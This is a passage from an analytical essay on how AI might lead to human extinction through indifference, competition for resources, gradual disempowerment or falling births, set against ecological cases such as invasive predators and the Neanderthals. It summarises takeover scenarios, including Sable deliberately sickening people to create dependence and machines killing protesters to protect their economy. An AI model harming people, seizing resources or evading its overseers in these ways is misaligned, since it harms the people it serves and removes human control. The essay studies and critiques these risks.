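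Being useful to an AI might also protect people, but Soares argues that it would do so only temporarily. Humans have not killed all the cows, although they are indifferent to most cows' interests. However, the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them. Similarly, an AI would have reason to trade with people only until it could turn the same matter into a better trading partner. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* makes the more general claim that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the dependence on people described by Richards and colleagues to last indefinitely, but it does not apply while the dependence lasts.

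### How much heat would it take?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable, summarised in a *Book review* on the site I'd Rather Be Writing. Sable first harms people deliberately, causing widespread illness that only its own treatments can hold back, so that they come to depend on it. The story ends without a coordinated attack, as fusion power plants multiply until the heat they give off as a by-product makes the Earth too hot for people, though not for factories, and boils away the oceans.

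A rough calculation shows how much growth that would take. The arithmetic is the author's own, and does not come from the book. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and, when its temperature is steady, gives off the same amount to space. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. That is about one six-thousandth of the sunlight. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if machines add heat *H* to absorbed sunlight *S*, the new temperature is roughly

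T(new) = T(old) × (1 + H/S)^¼

The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If *H* is half of *S*, the new temperature is 288 × 1.5^¼, or about 319 kelvin, some 30 degrees warmer. The heat required is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 3,000 times present energy use. Energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would reach that level in about 270 years. If it doubled every year, it would get there in less than 12.

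| Energy use compared with today | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming | Years at 3 per cent growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 times | 2 per cent | 1.5°C | 164 | 7 |
| 3,000 times | 50 per cent | 30°C | 271 | 11.6 |
| 6,000 times | 100 per cent | 55°C | 294 | 12.6 |
| 12,000 times | 200 per cent | 90°C | 318 | 13.6 |

By the same formula, today's waste heat warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree; present global warming comes mainly from greenhouse gases.

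Some people might survive thirty degrees of warming. If the whole planet warmed evenly, parts of the polar regions would still be cool enough for people, and RAND's team expected people to move there if they had to. But the example is lethal because growth continues. Two doublings later, the average temperature would be above the boiling point of water, and the people at the poles would die without anyone having to look for them. This directly challenges the premise that survivors die only if something pursues them.

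The faster schedule would also give people little warning. After seven years the warming would be about 1.5 degrees, and less than five years later it would be 30.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The formula leaves out feedbacks, and the real warming would probably be greater because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. The energy has to come from fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, since solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Growth must continue at the same rate throughout, and a doubling every year is hard to imagine unless machines build most of the new machines. The calculation also assumes that nobody can stop the process, which is the third premise of the argument.

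The most doubtful assumption is that the expansion stays on Earth. Heat would eventually hamper the machines as well, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would need few resources to expand into space. Soares's point that an AI could harvest energy from the Earth as well as the sun does not show that it would keep adding power plants to a planet where they had become difficult to cool. An AI in a hurry might still build on Earth first, since its factories would be there, and much of the damage could happen before it moved the rest of its industry into space. The calculation shows that a by-product could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but not how likely that is.

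### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson extend the idea in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They give the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" to the hypothesis that almost any goal would be fatal to humanity if an AI pursued it without limit, and they reconstruct a representative argument for it, with four premises:

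1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings unless something restrains it, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Disruption taken to the extreme would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People are also likely to object to the disruption, which can give the AI a reason to wipe them out in advance.
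4. Restrictions on what the AI may do will by default fail if the AI is powerful enough, because the world offers many ways round them, including some that its designers did not foresee.

The third premise covers extinction both as a by-product and as a precaution. The first premise is weaker than the claim that an AI will be indifferent, so it is easier to defend. An AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans would not be ignoring people, but it might best follow its instructions by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. To get from an imperfect goal to extinction, however, the argument has to assume unlimited optimisation. Kovarik and colleagues call this the "weak" version of the law because somebody who thinks AI poses little real danger could still accept it. It does not predict how much optimisation would be fatal, or whether any real system could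 achieve it.

They take no position on whether even the weak version is true. They ask what sort of model could test the argument, and they explain their method with the example of a rocket. Suppose Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A crude model may be good enough to check his reasoning, but it must include the Moon's motion.

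The method rules out many simple models of AI. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying values. A model must also let the AI take its environment apart, which excludes most video games because their scenery is inert. It must include outcomes that represent extinction, which a crash in a boat-racing game does not. It must contain at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as other agents who respond to what the AI does. Its makers must at least have tried to represent reality accurately, since otherwise they could build in whichever result they liked.

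A rigorous theoretical argument also requires that experts can find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. The real world satisfies every condition except this one, while simple problems that experts can solve tend to fail the others. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model satisfying all of them might be too complex to analyse.

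Experiments are an alternative, but they might require people to build ever more powerful AI, which would increase any existing danger. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that extinction from AI is "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real. If so, perhaps neither side can meet Khlaaf's demand for claims that can be proved or disproved. The lack of a proof would then be no reassurance to sceptics, and would leave Yudkowsky and Soares without a theorem to support their near-certainty.

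Researchers may be able to overcome some of this difficulty. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that they could divide the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. Their analysis covers only accidents with a single powerful agent whose goals differ from what its designers intended, but they expect that risks arising from society as a whole, without such an agent, would be just as hard to demonstrate formally.

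## The case that no single agent need be responsible

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on the fact that firms pay wages and governments build schools partly because they need what people give them in return. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more, and that this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that could manage without people. AI could gradually create such a society through choices that each seem sensible to the firm, ministry or household making them.

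### What institutions need from people

Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies grow and sell coffee because people who earn wages buy it. Earlier inventions took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people to find other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become able to do that other work too. If it did, those wages would stop, and companies would have more to gain from supplying one another's machines. A firm that had people check every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI was about to acquire, so employers would find fewer capable people and automate sooner.

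A government that depends on taxing its citizens needs them to be productive. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with states that depend on oil revenue, where people who pay little tax take less part in politics and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position as those oil states.

Rulers also need soldiers and police. If they treat the population too badly, the army they recruited from it may overthrow them or let someone else do so, and individual soldiers may refuse to shoot. Automated forces would remove these checks, and automated surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it got under way. Governments also depend on most people paying their taxes and obeying the law without being forced to, and on officials using their own judgement when they apply rules. A government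 that ran its offices with AI would need less cooperation from both the public and officials.

The oil states are the best evidence for this part of the argument, because their governments already need their citizens less, but the evidence is mixed. Kuwait can do without its citizens' taxes and still gives them generous benefits, so such a government will not necessarily neglect its people. However, Kuwait still needs people to run the country, and there is not yet an example of a state without that need.

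### Why one institution might not rescue another

If companies stopped serving people, voters could ask the state to step in. Suppose AI had taken most jobs and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the government for it and would have lost their economic hold over the government, which would no longer rely on them for revenue.

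Companies can also use their money to change what governments do. The tobacco industry spent decades trying to influence policy and public attitudes. AI companies already have reasons to oppose some regulation, and the more they earn, the more they can spend opposing it.

People could also lose control of culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and responded to most of the world's writing. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona known as Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the data on which companies train new models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce a similar persona in unrelated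 models. Sydney did little harm, but the persona has persisted despite companies' efforts to suppress it.

Countries also compete, and one that restricted AI to protect its citizens' influence would give up growth and military strength that its rivals might keep. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

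*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later criticism, questions whether institutions today serve people as well as the argument assumes. If they don't, people are less able to correct a harmful change than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but it also means that people can survive under institutions that serve them badly, as many have.

### Abandoned farmland

Critch and Tsimerman's abandoned-farmland scenario is more specific. It is one of several they sort with a decision tree. They first ask whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If so, they ask who held that intent, considering states first, then other institutions, individuals and finally AI systems. Each scenario goes into the earliest category that fits, so a war that states began and AI systems finished would go under states.

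Their unintentional scenario begins with language models handling business letters by 2026. Cheap humanoid robots follow, and many owners come to see theirs as friends. Campaigners argue that robots are a slave race, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Human voters become a minority, so when landowners replace crops with solar panels, people have neither the money nor the votes to stop them. Pollution that is toxic only to people also rises in some regions, and most of those still alive die within a few years. The dates are very early, but the same sequence could happen later if people still gave robots property and votes, which in the scenario they do out of sympathy.

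Even in this scenario, machines deliberately kill some people "as pests" when they protest violently to regain control of the political system. This is a difficulty for the rule that an intent to kill some people makes the whole event intentional if nearly everyone dies as a result. Critch and Tsimerman could reply that the starvation comes from the change in land use, and that the killings are a separate, much smaller event. But if the protesters would otherwise have reopened the farms, the later deaths resulted partly from killing them, and the rule would seem to make the whole event intentional.

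The machines in this story are protecting an economy that happens to leave no room for people, but they are still not pursuing extinction. However, it is hard to imagine billions of hungry people leaving farmland alone unless something keeps them off it. A process like this may need no agent that aims at extinction, but it probably needs agents willing to use force to keep it going.

Their scenario of intentional killing by AI includes a war, but it ends when AI systems that no longer need human workers harvest the living world, including the surviving people, for fuel and building material. That ending is closer to Soares's account of indifference than to a campaign against humanity.

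Critch and Tsimerman leave falling births out of their taxonomy because killing is more abrupt, and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is a mistake.

### Humans and machines competing for resources

The economist Anton Korinek has studied how people could lose their livelihoods to machines without anyone attacking them. For most of history, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was scarce and people were plentiful. Populations grew until an extra worker produced just enough to live on, and in purely economic terms "the marginal human was dispensable". The Industrial Revolution made labour scarce. In a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek credits that scarcity with raising living standards in advanced countries roughly twentyfold. AI could end the scarcity, because a company could add workers by starting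 up another server farm.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines in the same way. Each needs resources to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies work. In his simplest example, output is

Y = T^α × (A(h) L(h) + A(m) L(m))^(1−α)

where *T* is a fixed supply of something like land or energy, *L*(h) and *L*(m) are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*(h) and *A*(m) are the amounts of work that one of each can do. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the fixed resource matters. Because *T* does not grow, each additional worker of either sort adds less than the one before.

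Suppose firms go on building machines as long as a machine earns more than its upkeep, which Korinek writes as *s*(m). Competition then drives a machine's earnings down to *s*(m). A person doing the same kind of work earns in proportion to how much of it he can do, so

human wage = (A(h) / A(m)) × s(m)

If a machine cost 2,000 a year to run and did the work of ten people, a person's wage would fall to 200. The person could still find work at that wage, because the work is worth 200, but could not live on it. Economists often point out that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at producing everything. Korinek replies in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI* that this principle guarantees some gain from trade, but not that the gain will be enough to live on.

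Korinek then lets the machines' productivity grow indefinitely. In his model the human population shrinks towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the income from scarce resources, and machines get no more than their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

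This model is an economic version of competitive exclusion. It comes closer than anything in Kulveit and colleagues' paper to showing that competition alone could end the species. But it assumes that machines keep improving while the supply of land and energy stays fixed, and even then the human population approaches zero only in the long run.

If full automation arrives, machines may well be able to do without human labour. It would also be hard for machines and people to avoid competing for resources, since crops and solar panels both need sunlit land, although machines could make more use of deserts. Most of people's protection would therefore have to come from ownership. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people lose that protection when countries grant robots property rights.

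Legal ownership might not be enough either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of economic research on AI systems that act for people, describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that tend to multiply faster than the others. According to the survey, if buyers cannot reliably identify the mutants, prices no longer direct resources to where they are useful. Machines could then use up resources that people still legally owned.

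### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a household has a fixed income of 10,000 a year and needs 500 a year for the food, water, heat and shelter that keep it alive. Firms that run machines want the land and energy used to provide these necessities, and their bids raise the cost by 20 per cent a year. After *n* years the cost is 500 × 1.2ⁿ, which equals the household's whole income when 1.2ⁿ = 20, after a little over 16 years.

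For most of that time the household looks safe. After 8 years necessities take about a fifth of its income, and after 12 years they take less than half. After 15 years they take more than three-quarters, and before the end of the 17th year the household can no longer pay for them.

| Change to the example | When necessities cost more than income |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.4 years |
| The law holds half of the necessities at their original price | 20.1 years |
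| Income is 20,000 instead of 10,000 | 20.2 years |
| Income grows by 10 per cent a year | 34.4 years |
| The household also owns shares paying 500 a year, rising by 20 per cent a year | Never |
| The state pays for necessities, whatever they cost | Never, while the state pays |
| The law reserves enough farmland, water and energy to keep the cost at 500 | Never, while the law holds |

Doubling the household's income gains it less than four years, because the cost of necessities keeps compounding. Owning a few shares gains it far more time, provided the dividends keep pace with that cost. A family with no shares could therefore starve next door to one that owned some. For everyone to die in this way, every household would have to run out of money, with no state willing to pay and no protected land left.

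The 20 per cent figure is the assumption most open to doubt. Cheaper software and manufacturing do not necessarily make land more expensive. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), that depends on whether rising productivity frees money that buyers then spend on competing for things in fixed supply. In the paper's model, rents can rise sharply or hardly change.

Governments could probably afford to help people displaced by AI. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, find that under plausible conditions taxation could compensate those who lose out, even if machines came to dominate human labour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise treats meeting people's needs after displacement as a large part of managing this risk. Kulveit and colleagues raise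 the political question of whether governments would keep paying.

### Wild animals and domestic ones

The arguments so far require only that machines do what their owners or the market rewards. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the AI systems themselves would change for the worse. Natural selection operates on things that vary and compete, and selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. AI developers produce many versions of their systems, customers prefer some to others, and developers copy and build on the successful ones. Traits that help a system spread would become common whether or not they were good for people.

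*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI wants anything for itself. For example, an AI might help developers design more intelligent successors that are harder to understand. The developers would welcome the help but would end up with less control.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the argument from Darwinian selection more seriously than instrumental convergence, which he calls weak and speculative in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in computers as in living things, but he doubts that AI is undergoing that sort of selection. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection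 becomes less like evolution in the wild as intelligent, far-sighted agents take more control of it. They compare AI to domestic animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a summary of a talk by Boudry, says that people could shape AI in the same way even in a highly competitive race.

This reply is strong as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. A breeder can easily notice that a dog bites, but would have more trouble with a trait that appeared only when nobody was looking, or if the dogs controlled the breeding. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more worrying if AI systems design their successors than if customers compare products.

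An AI's docility also protects only its owner. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tenants to make room for sheep farming, which brought in more rent. The tameness of the sheep did not protect the tenants. An obedient AI that helped a landowner replace crops with solar panels would do as much damage as a selfish one, so Boudry and Friederich's reply does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues. Many of the evicted Highlanders survived by moving elsewhere, which people could not do if the same thing were happening everywhere.

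### From lost power to death

Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could lead to extinction because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes a great deal of the world's resources. But survival takes much less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Critch, in a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50 per cent, in addition to the risk from the first very capable systems. He expects the cause to be pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. His estimate is a personal belief, and the claim that losing power would lead to extinction remains the weakest part of the case.

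People would have time to notice a slow process, and one critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it would be easier to understand and correct than a sudden takeover. The critic adds that people could use AI to help them respond, and would have an enormous incentive to act if everybody were losing out. However, people might spend years getting richer before anything went visibly wrong. In the economic model of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation first raises wages and later lowers them, and the fall starts sooner if some resource is in fixed supply. People would certainly notice hunger, but by then they might have lost most of their power to do anything about it.

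People could vote for a government that promised to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form while officials come to rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws. The critic sees nothing wrong with that if the AI is truthful and serves people well, since it might govern better than people do. The critic would also give every voter an AI to represent their interests. Voting could therefore still protect people's lives if AI systems stay loyal to the people they work for. If they don't, the danger comes at least partly from the AI systems' aims, and not only from competition between institutions.

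Human ownership of capital seems to be the best defence. If AI systems earn no wages, the critic argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between copies could push those down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed this objection in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He favours such protections but compares human owners to the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and largely missed out on the new wealth it created. The comparison supports the claim that owners can lose their power, but it is much weaker evidence that they would die, because the aristocrats still lived in some comfort after losing their dominance.

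Withdrawing support is a weaker defence, because it works only against institutions that need support. A general strike can bring down a government that needs engineers to run its power stations, but it would have little effect on one whose power stations are automated. People therefore have the most bargaining power early on, when they have the least reason to use it. Once they lose it, they might turn to armed resistance, which fails in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

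The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that would make the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe is coming, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start a run on it, so fear of AI could produce mass movements and political conflict well before AI had displaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that competition would wear it down, but Jedlička is right that they treat it mainly as something to overcome. His objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, although a society in violent conflict over AI would not necessarily be safer.

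Even if most people lost their influence, a few might keep theirs. The critic asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control without AI betraying them. They number only a few dozen, they could ask a truthful AI where their policies were leading, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal with one another. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of *everyone*, with AI reliably under control, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. A commenter on the LessWrong post presenting Kulveit and colleagues' paper also finds concentrated power more likely, but agrees that people would struggle to regain some of their present protections.

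This is the most important objection where extinction is concerned. A world run by a few dozen people could be terrible for everybody else, but the rulers would still be alive and would probably want other people around. For humans to go extinct, the rulers would also have to lose control, or permit something that kills them along with their subjects. Global pollution might do that, since money cannot buy protection from it indefinitely, but anyone still in charge would have a strong reason to stop it.

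The critic also builds the strongest version of the opposing case and finds it more persuasive than expected. About twenty companies and several rival blocs develop AI, and hundreds of other firms adapt it for customers. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who hand over more control get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. Cautious people keep their shares but become a shrinking minority. No small group is in charge, so no group can stop the process. This version answers the objection about rulers fairly well. It still describes a loss of control over the future, and would need something like Korinek's competition for resources to explain why people would die.

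### Fewer births

Korinek's model multiplies the present population by a growth factor that depends on the resources each person gets. The factor is below one if people starve or if they have too few children to replace themselves, and the model does not distinguish between the two. A couple who could afford to feed themselves but not a child would contribute to the decline without anyone dying early.

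AI could also reduce births in a society where nobody was poor. Companies already sell AI romantic partners, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such systems to offer more patience and affection than most people can find elsewhere. Their argument about culture also applies to childless ways of life. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, relied on converts and have almost died out. If AI systems could promote a childless way of life indefinitely, it would no longer depend on having enough living followers to pass it on.

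Falling births would take a long time to end the species. If each generation were half the size of the last and generations were 30 years apart, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to 4,000 in about 630 years. If each generation were a tenth the size, this would take about 190 years. The last people would die within little more than a century only if births stopped completely.

The decline would also have to affect every group. Suppose 99 per cent of couples had one child each and the other 1 per cent had three, and their descendants did the same. Ignoring early deaths, the population would fall to about 900 million after five generations and then start to grow, because by then most people would come from the larger families. Communities that avoided AI companions would be well placed to keep having children, as long as they owned their land or could still afford to live on it.

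## What past extinctions show about pursuit, competition and chance

No one deliberately caused the extinction of the great auk, the sea mink or the Rocky Mountain locust, but three examples cannot show how often species die out that way. For a wider set of extinctions, it helps to ask whether anything had to pursue the species, and whether the cause had to be superior to it, meaning cleverer, stronger or better adapted. People arguing about AI tend to merge these questions because a superintelligence would be superior by definition, but in nature the two often have different answers.

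Animals can pursue individual prey, as a cat pursues a bird, but as far as anyone knows, only people can aim to make a species extinct. For most of the extinction record, then, the useful question is whether anything had to pursue individual members of the species.

### The mathematics of competitive exclusion

The standard model of two populations that need the same resources comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked independently in the 1920s. Suppose an island could feed 1,000 residents if they had it to themselves, or 2,000 newcomers if they did. Ecologists call these numbers carrying capacities. With *R* residents and *N* newcomers,

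yearly change in residents = g × R × (1 − (R + aN) / 1,000)

yearly change in newcomers = h × N × (1 − (N + bR) / 2,000)

where *g* and *h* are the rates at which each population grows when food is plentiful. One newcomer takes up *a* of the residents' places, and one resident takes up *b* of the newcomers' places. A population grows while its outer bracket is positive and shrinks while it is negative.

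If *a* is 1.0 and *b* is 0.5, the first newcomers multiply because the 1,000 residents take up only 500 of the newcomers' 2,000 places. Once there are more than 1,000 newcomers, they take up all the residents' places, and the residents decline however few are left. The island ends up with 2,000 newcomers and no residents. If *a* is 0.4 instead, even 2,000 newcomers take up only 800 of the residents' 1,000 places, so the residents survive, and the populations settle at 250 residents and 1,875 newcomers.

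| Residents' places taken up by one newcomer | Newcomers the island could feed alone | Residents in the end | Newcomers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 250 | 1,875 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 842 | 1,579 |
| 0.4 | 2,400 | 50 | 2,375 |
| 0.4 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

The equations have no term for intent. Whether the residents survive depends on how much the two populations' needs overlap and on how many newcomers the island can feed. Even if the residents can survive that overlap at first, the same overlap can wipe them out later if the newcomers find ways to support more of their own kind. Roughly the same thing happens to people in Korinek's model as machines improve.

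The newcomers in this example make better use of the island, but a competitor can win without being superior. Suppose two populations grow equally fast and each has a carrying capacity of 1,000, but each individual lowers the other population's capacity by 1.5, perhaps by spoiling its food. The population that starts larger then eliminates the other. If each individual instead lowers the other population's capacity by exactly one, neither population has a competitive advantage, and chance determines which survives.

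Exclusion can also be slow. If the residents can grow by at most 2 per cent a year, and 2,000 newcomers are already established, the last 100 residents take about 225 years to fall to one.

Few real species overlap as completely as the populations in the table's first row. Zach Freitas-Groff writes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of historical base rates for AI risk, that the principle of competitive exclusion "appears not to have much empirical support".

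### Predators and competitors among introduced species

People have carried thousands of species to places where they did not live before, and some of these invaders have helped cause extinctions. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists invaders as one of the causes of 261 out of 782 animal extinctions, making them the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and farming. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* cites a lower share, about 16 per cent of all documented extinctions. *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* puts the share on oceanic islands at 86 per cent.

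Predators seem to do most of this damage. *Scientists' warning* reports that they are far more likely than competitors to wipe out a native species. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* found that four of the twelve mammal groups it compared accounted for most of the variation in islands' losses of threatened vertebrates. The four were rats, cats, pigs, and a combined group of mongooses and mustelids (weasels and their relatives), all of which eat animals or eggs. Freitas-Groff roughly estimates that each predatory mammal people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction there by about 0.6 percentage points, while each plant-eating mammal did not raise it.

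This pattern is the best biological evidence for the view that extinction needs a pursuer. A plausible explanation is that predators kill the residents directly, while residents who lose food to a competitor can often survive in a part of the habitat that suits them better than it suits the competitor.

The Pacific rat was New Zealand's only rodent for 600 years. According to *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, it vanished from most of the North Island in the 1850s and most of the South Island in the 1890s, as mice and Norway rats spread from European ships. Researchers still dispute whether competition or predation by other rats was responsible. A few populations survived in Fiordland, in the far south-west, and on islands as small as five hectares. Since 1984 people have sought out and eradicated many of the island populations that had survived the newcomers' spread.

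However, the record of introduced predators only partly supports the pursuer view. A cat that hunts the last birds on an island would lose nothing if a pair survived on a rock offshore. The extinctions that cats cause are therefore side effects, if we judge them by what an agent would do about survivors. The island evidence suggests that species seldom disappear unless something kills the individuals, but not that the killer has to want the species gone. The machines in Critch and Tsimerman's story resemble the cat in this respect, because they kill protesters to protect an economy.

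A predator that lives on one kind of prey usually runs short of food, and its numbers fall, before the prey dies out. *Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island* discusses an exception called hyper-predation. If cats have plenty of other food, such as introduced rabbits and mice, they stay numerous even when native animals become rare, and they keep eating the few they meet.

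The record may also make competition look weaker than it is. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* used mathematical models in which people repeatedly introduced invaders that had escaped their natural enemies. These invaders could eventually drive similar native species locally extinct after a gradual shift in numbers, most likely when the environment was also changing in other ways. Good records of invasions cover only a few centuries, so some extinctions of this kind may not have happened yet. But this is a theoretical result about local losses, and many competitors that met through natural migrations have coexisted for millions of years.

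The two causes can be difficult to tell apart in the field. In Mauritius, people living near the study sites of *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* reported that the giant gecko made native geckos disappear in less than 12 years. It is aggressive towards them where they feed on flowers and tree sap, and it may also eat them.

### Hunting a species to extinction without noticing

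Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other very large animals, known as megafauna, died out towards the end of the last ice age or in the millennia after it. Freitas-Groff, using figures from a 2008 study, says that half of megafauna species and two-thirds of genera (groups of closely related species) died out after people arrived. Scientists dispute how much of the loss was due to hunting and how much to climate. But hunters could have wiped out a species without intending to or even knowing it.

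Suppose, using invented figures, that a population of 100,000 large, slow-breeding animals could grow by at most 2 per cent a year without hunting. Hunters kill 2.5 per cent of them each year, so the population shrinks by half a per cent a year. Someone who hunted for 30 years would see it fall by 14 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from a run of bad seasons. After 2,000 years about four animals would be left. The hunters kill 2,500 animals in the first year, when they could have killed 2,000 a year indefinitely. The species therefore dies out because of an excess of 500 deaths each year for every 100,000 animals. The same rate of hunting would make little difference to rabbits, which breed far faster.

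The calculation assumes that people keep killing the same share of the animals as they become rare. Hunters who ate only mammoth would have had to move away or starve as mammoths became scarce, but those who lived mainly on deer could have kept killing any mammoth they came across, which would be another case of hyper-predation. The hunters had better weapons and planning than any animal they faced, and they pursued individual animals, but the extinction did not require anyone to intend it.

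### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer parallel to modern people than any bird or mammoth. They made tools, hunted together and shared childcare, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans were spreading across Europe. Researchers have modelled their disappearance in several ways and disagree about whether it required modern humans to be superior.

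Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out even if they had been identical to modern humans and had never competed with them. By one estimate there were only 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals. The team took birth and death rates from hunter-gatherers and standard life tables, and simulated populations for up to 10,000 years. They looked at inbreeding, at chance fluctuations in births, deaths and the ratio of the sexes, and at Allee effects, which are the problems of living at low density, such as finding a partner or enough helpers. They described the Allee effect on births with a formula:

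share of women giving birth in a year = p × N / (N + A)

Here *N* is the size of the population, *p* is the share who would give birth if numbers were not a problem, and *A* is the strength of the effect. The team set *p* at 0.33, or one birth every three years. With *A* at 301, a population that started at 1,000 went extinct in all ten simulations. At first, the effect would only lengthen the time between births from three years to four, which is normal among some hunter-gatherers today. But by the same formula, the gap grows to nearly five years when the population falls to 500, and to about 12 years when it falls to 100.

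Inbreeding alone is unlikely to have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Vaesen and colleagues think modern humans may have contributed simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. That isolation would have been a side effect that the settlers almost certainly didn't foresee.

*Living on the edge* modelled the population differently and also found it fragile. A fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children, too small for any parent to notice, led to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4 per cent led to it in 10,000.

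The main difficulty with explaining the Neanderthals' extinction by their small numbers alone is the timing. Neanderthals had been few for more than 300,000 years, and they died out just as modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive by chance for a very long time before it dies out. That is true, but it means the extinction coincided with the arrival of modern humans only by chance.

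In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) show how modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being superior. In their simulations, bands of hunter-gatherers die out at random, and an offshoot of another randomly chosen band of either species takes over the territory. Occasionally, a band of modern humans also arrives from Africa. Because migrants keep arriving, modern humans can return to Europe however many times they die out there, but the loss of the Neanderthals is permanent.

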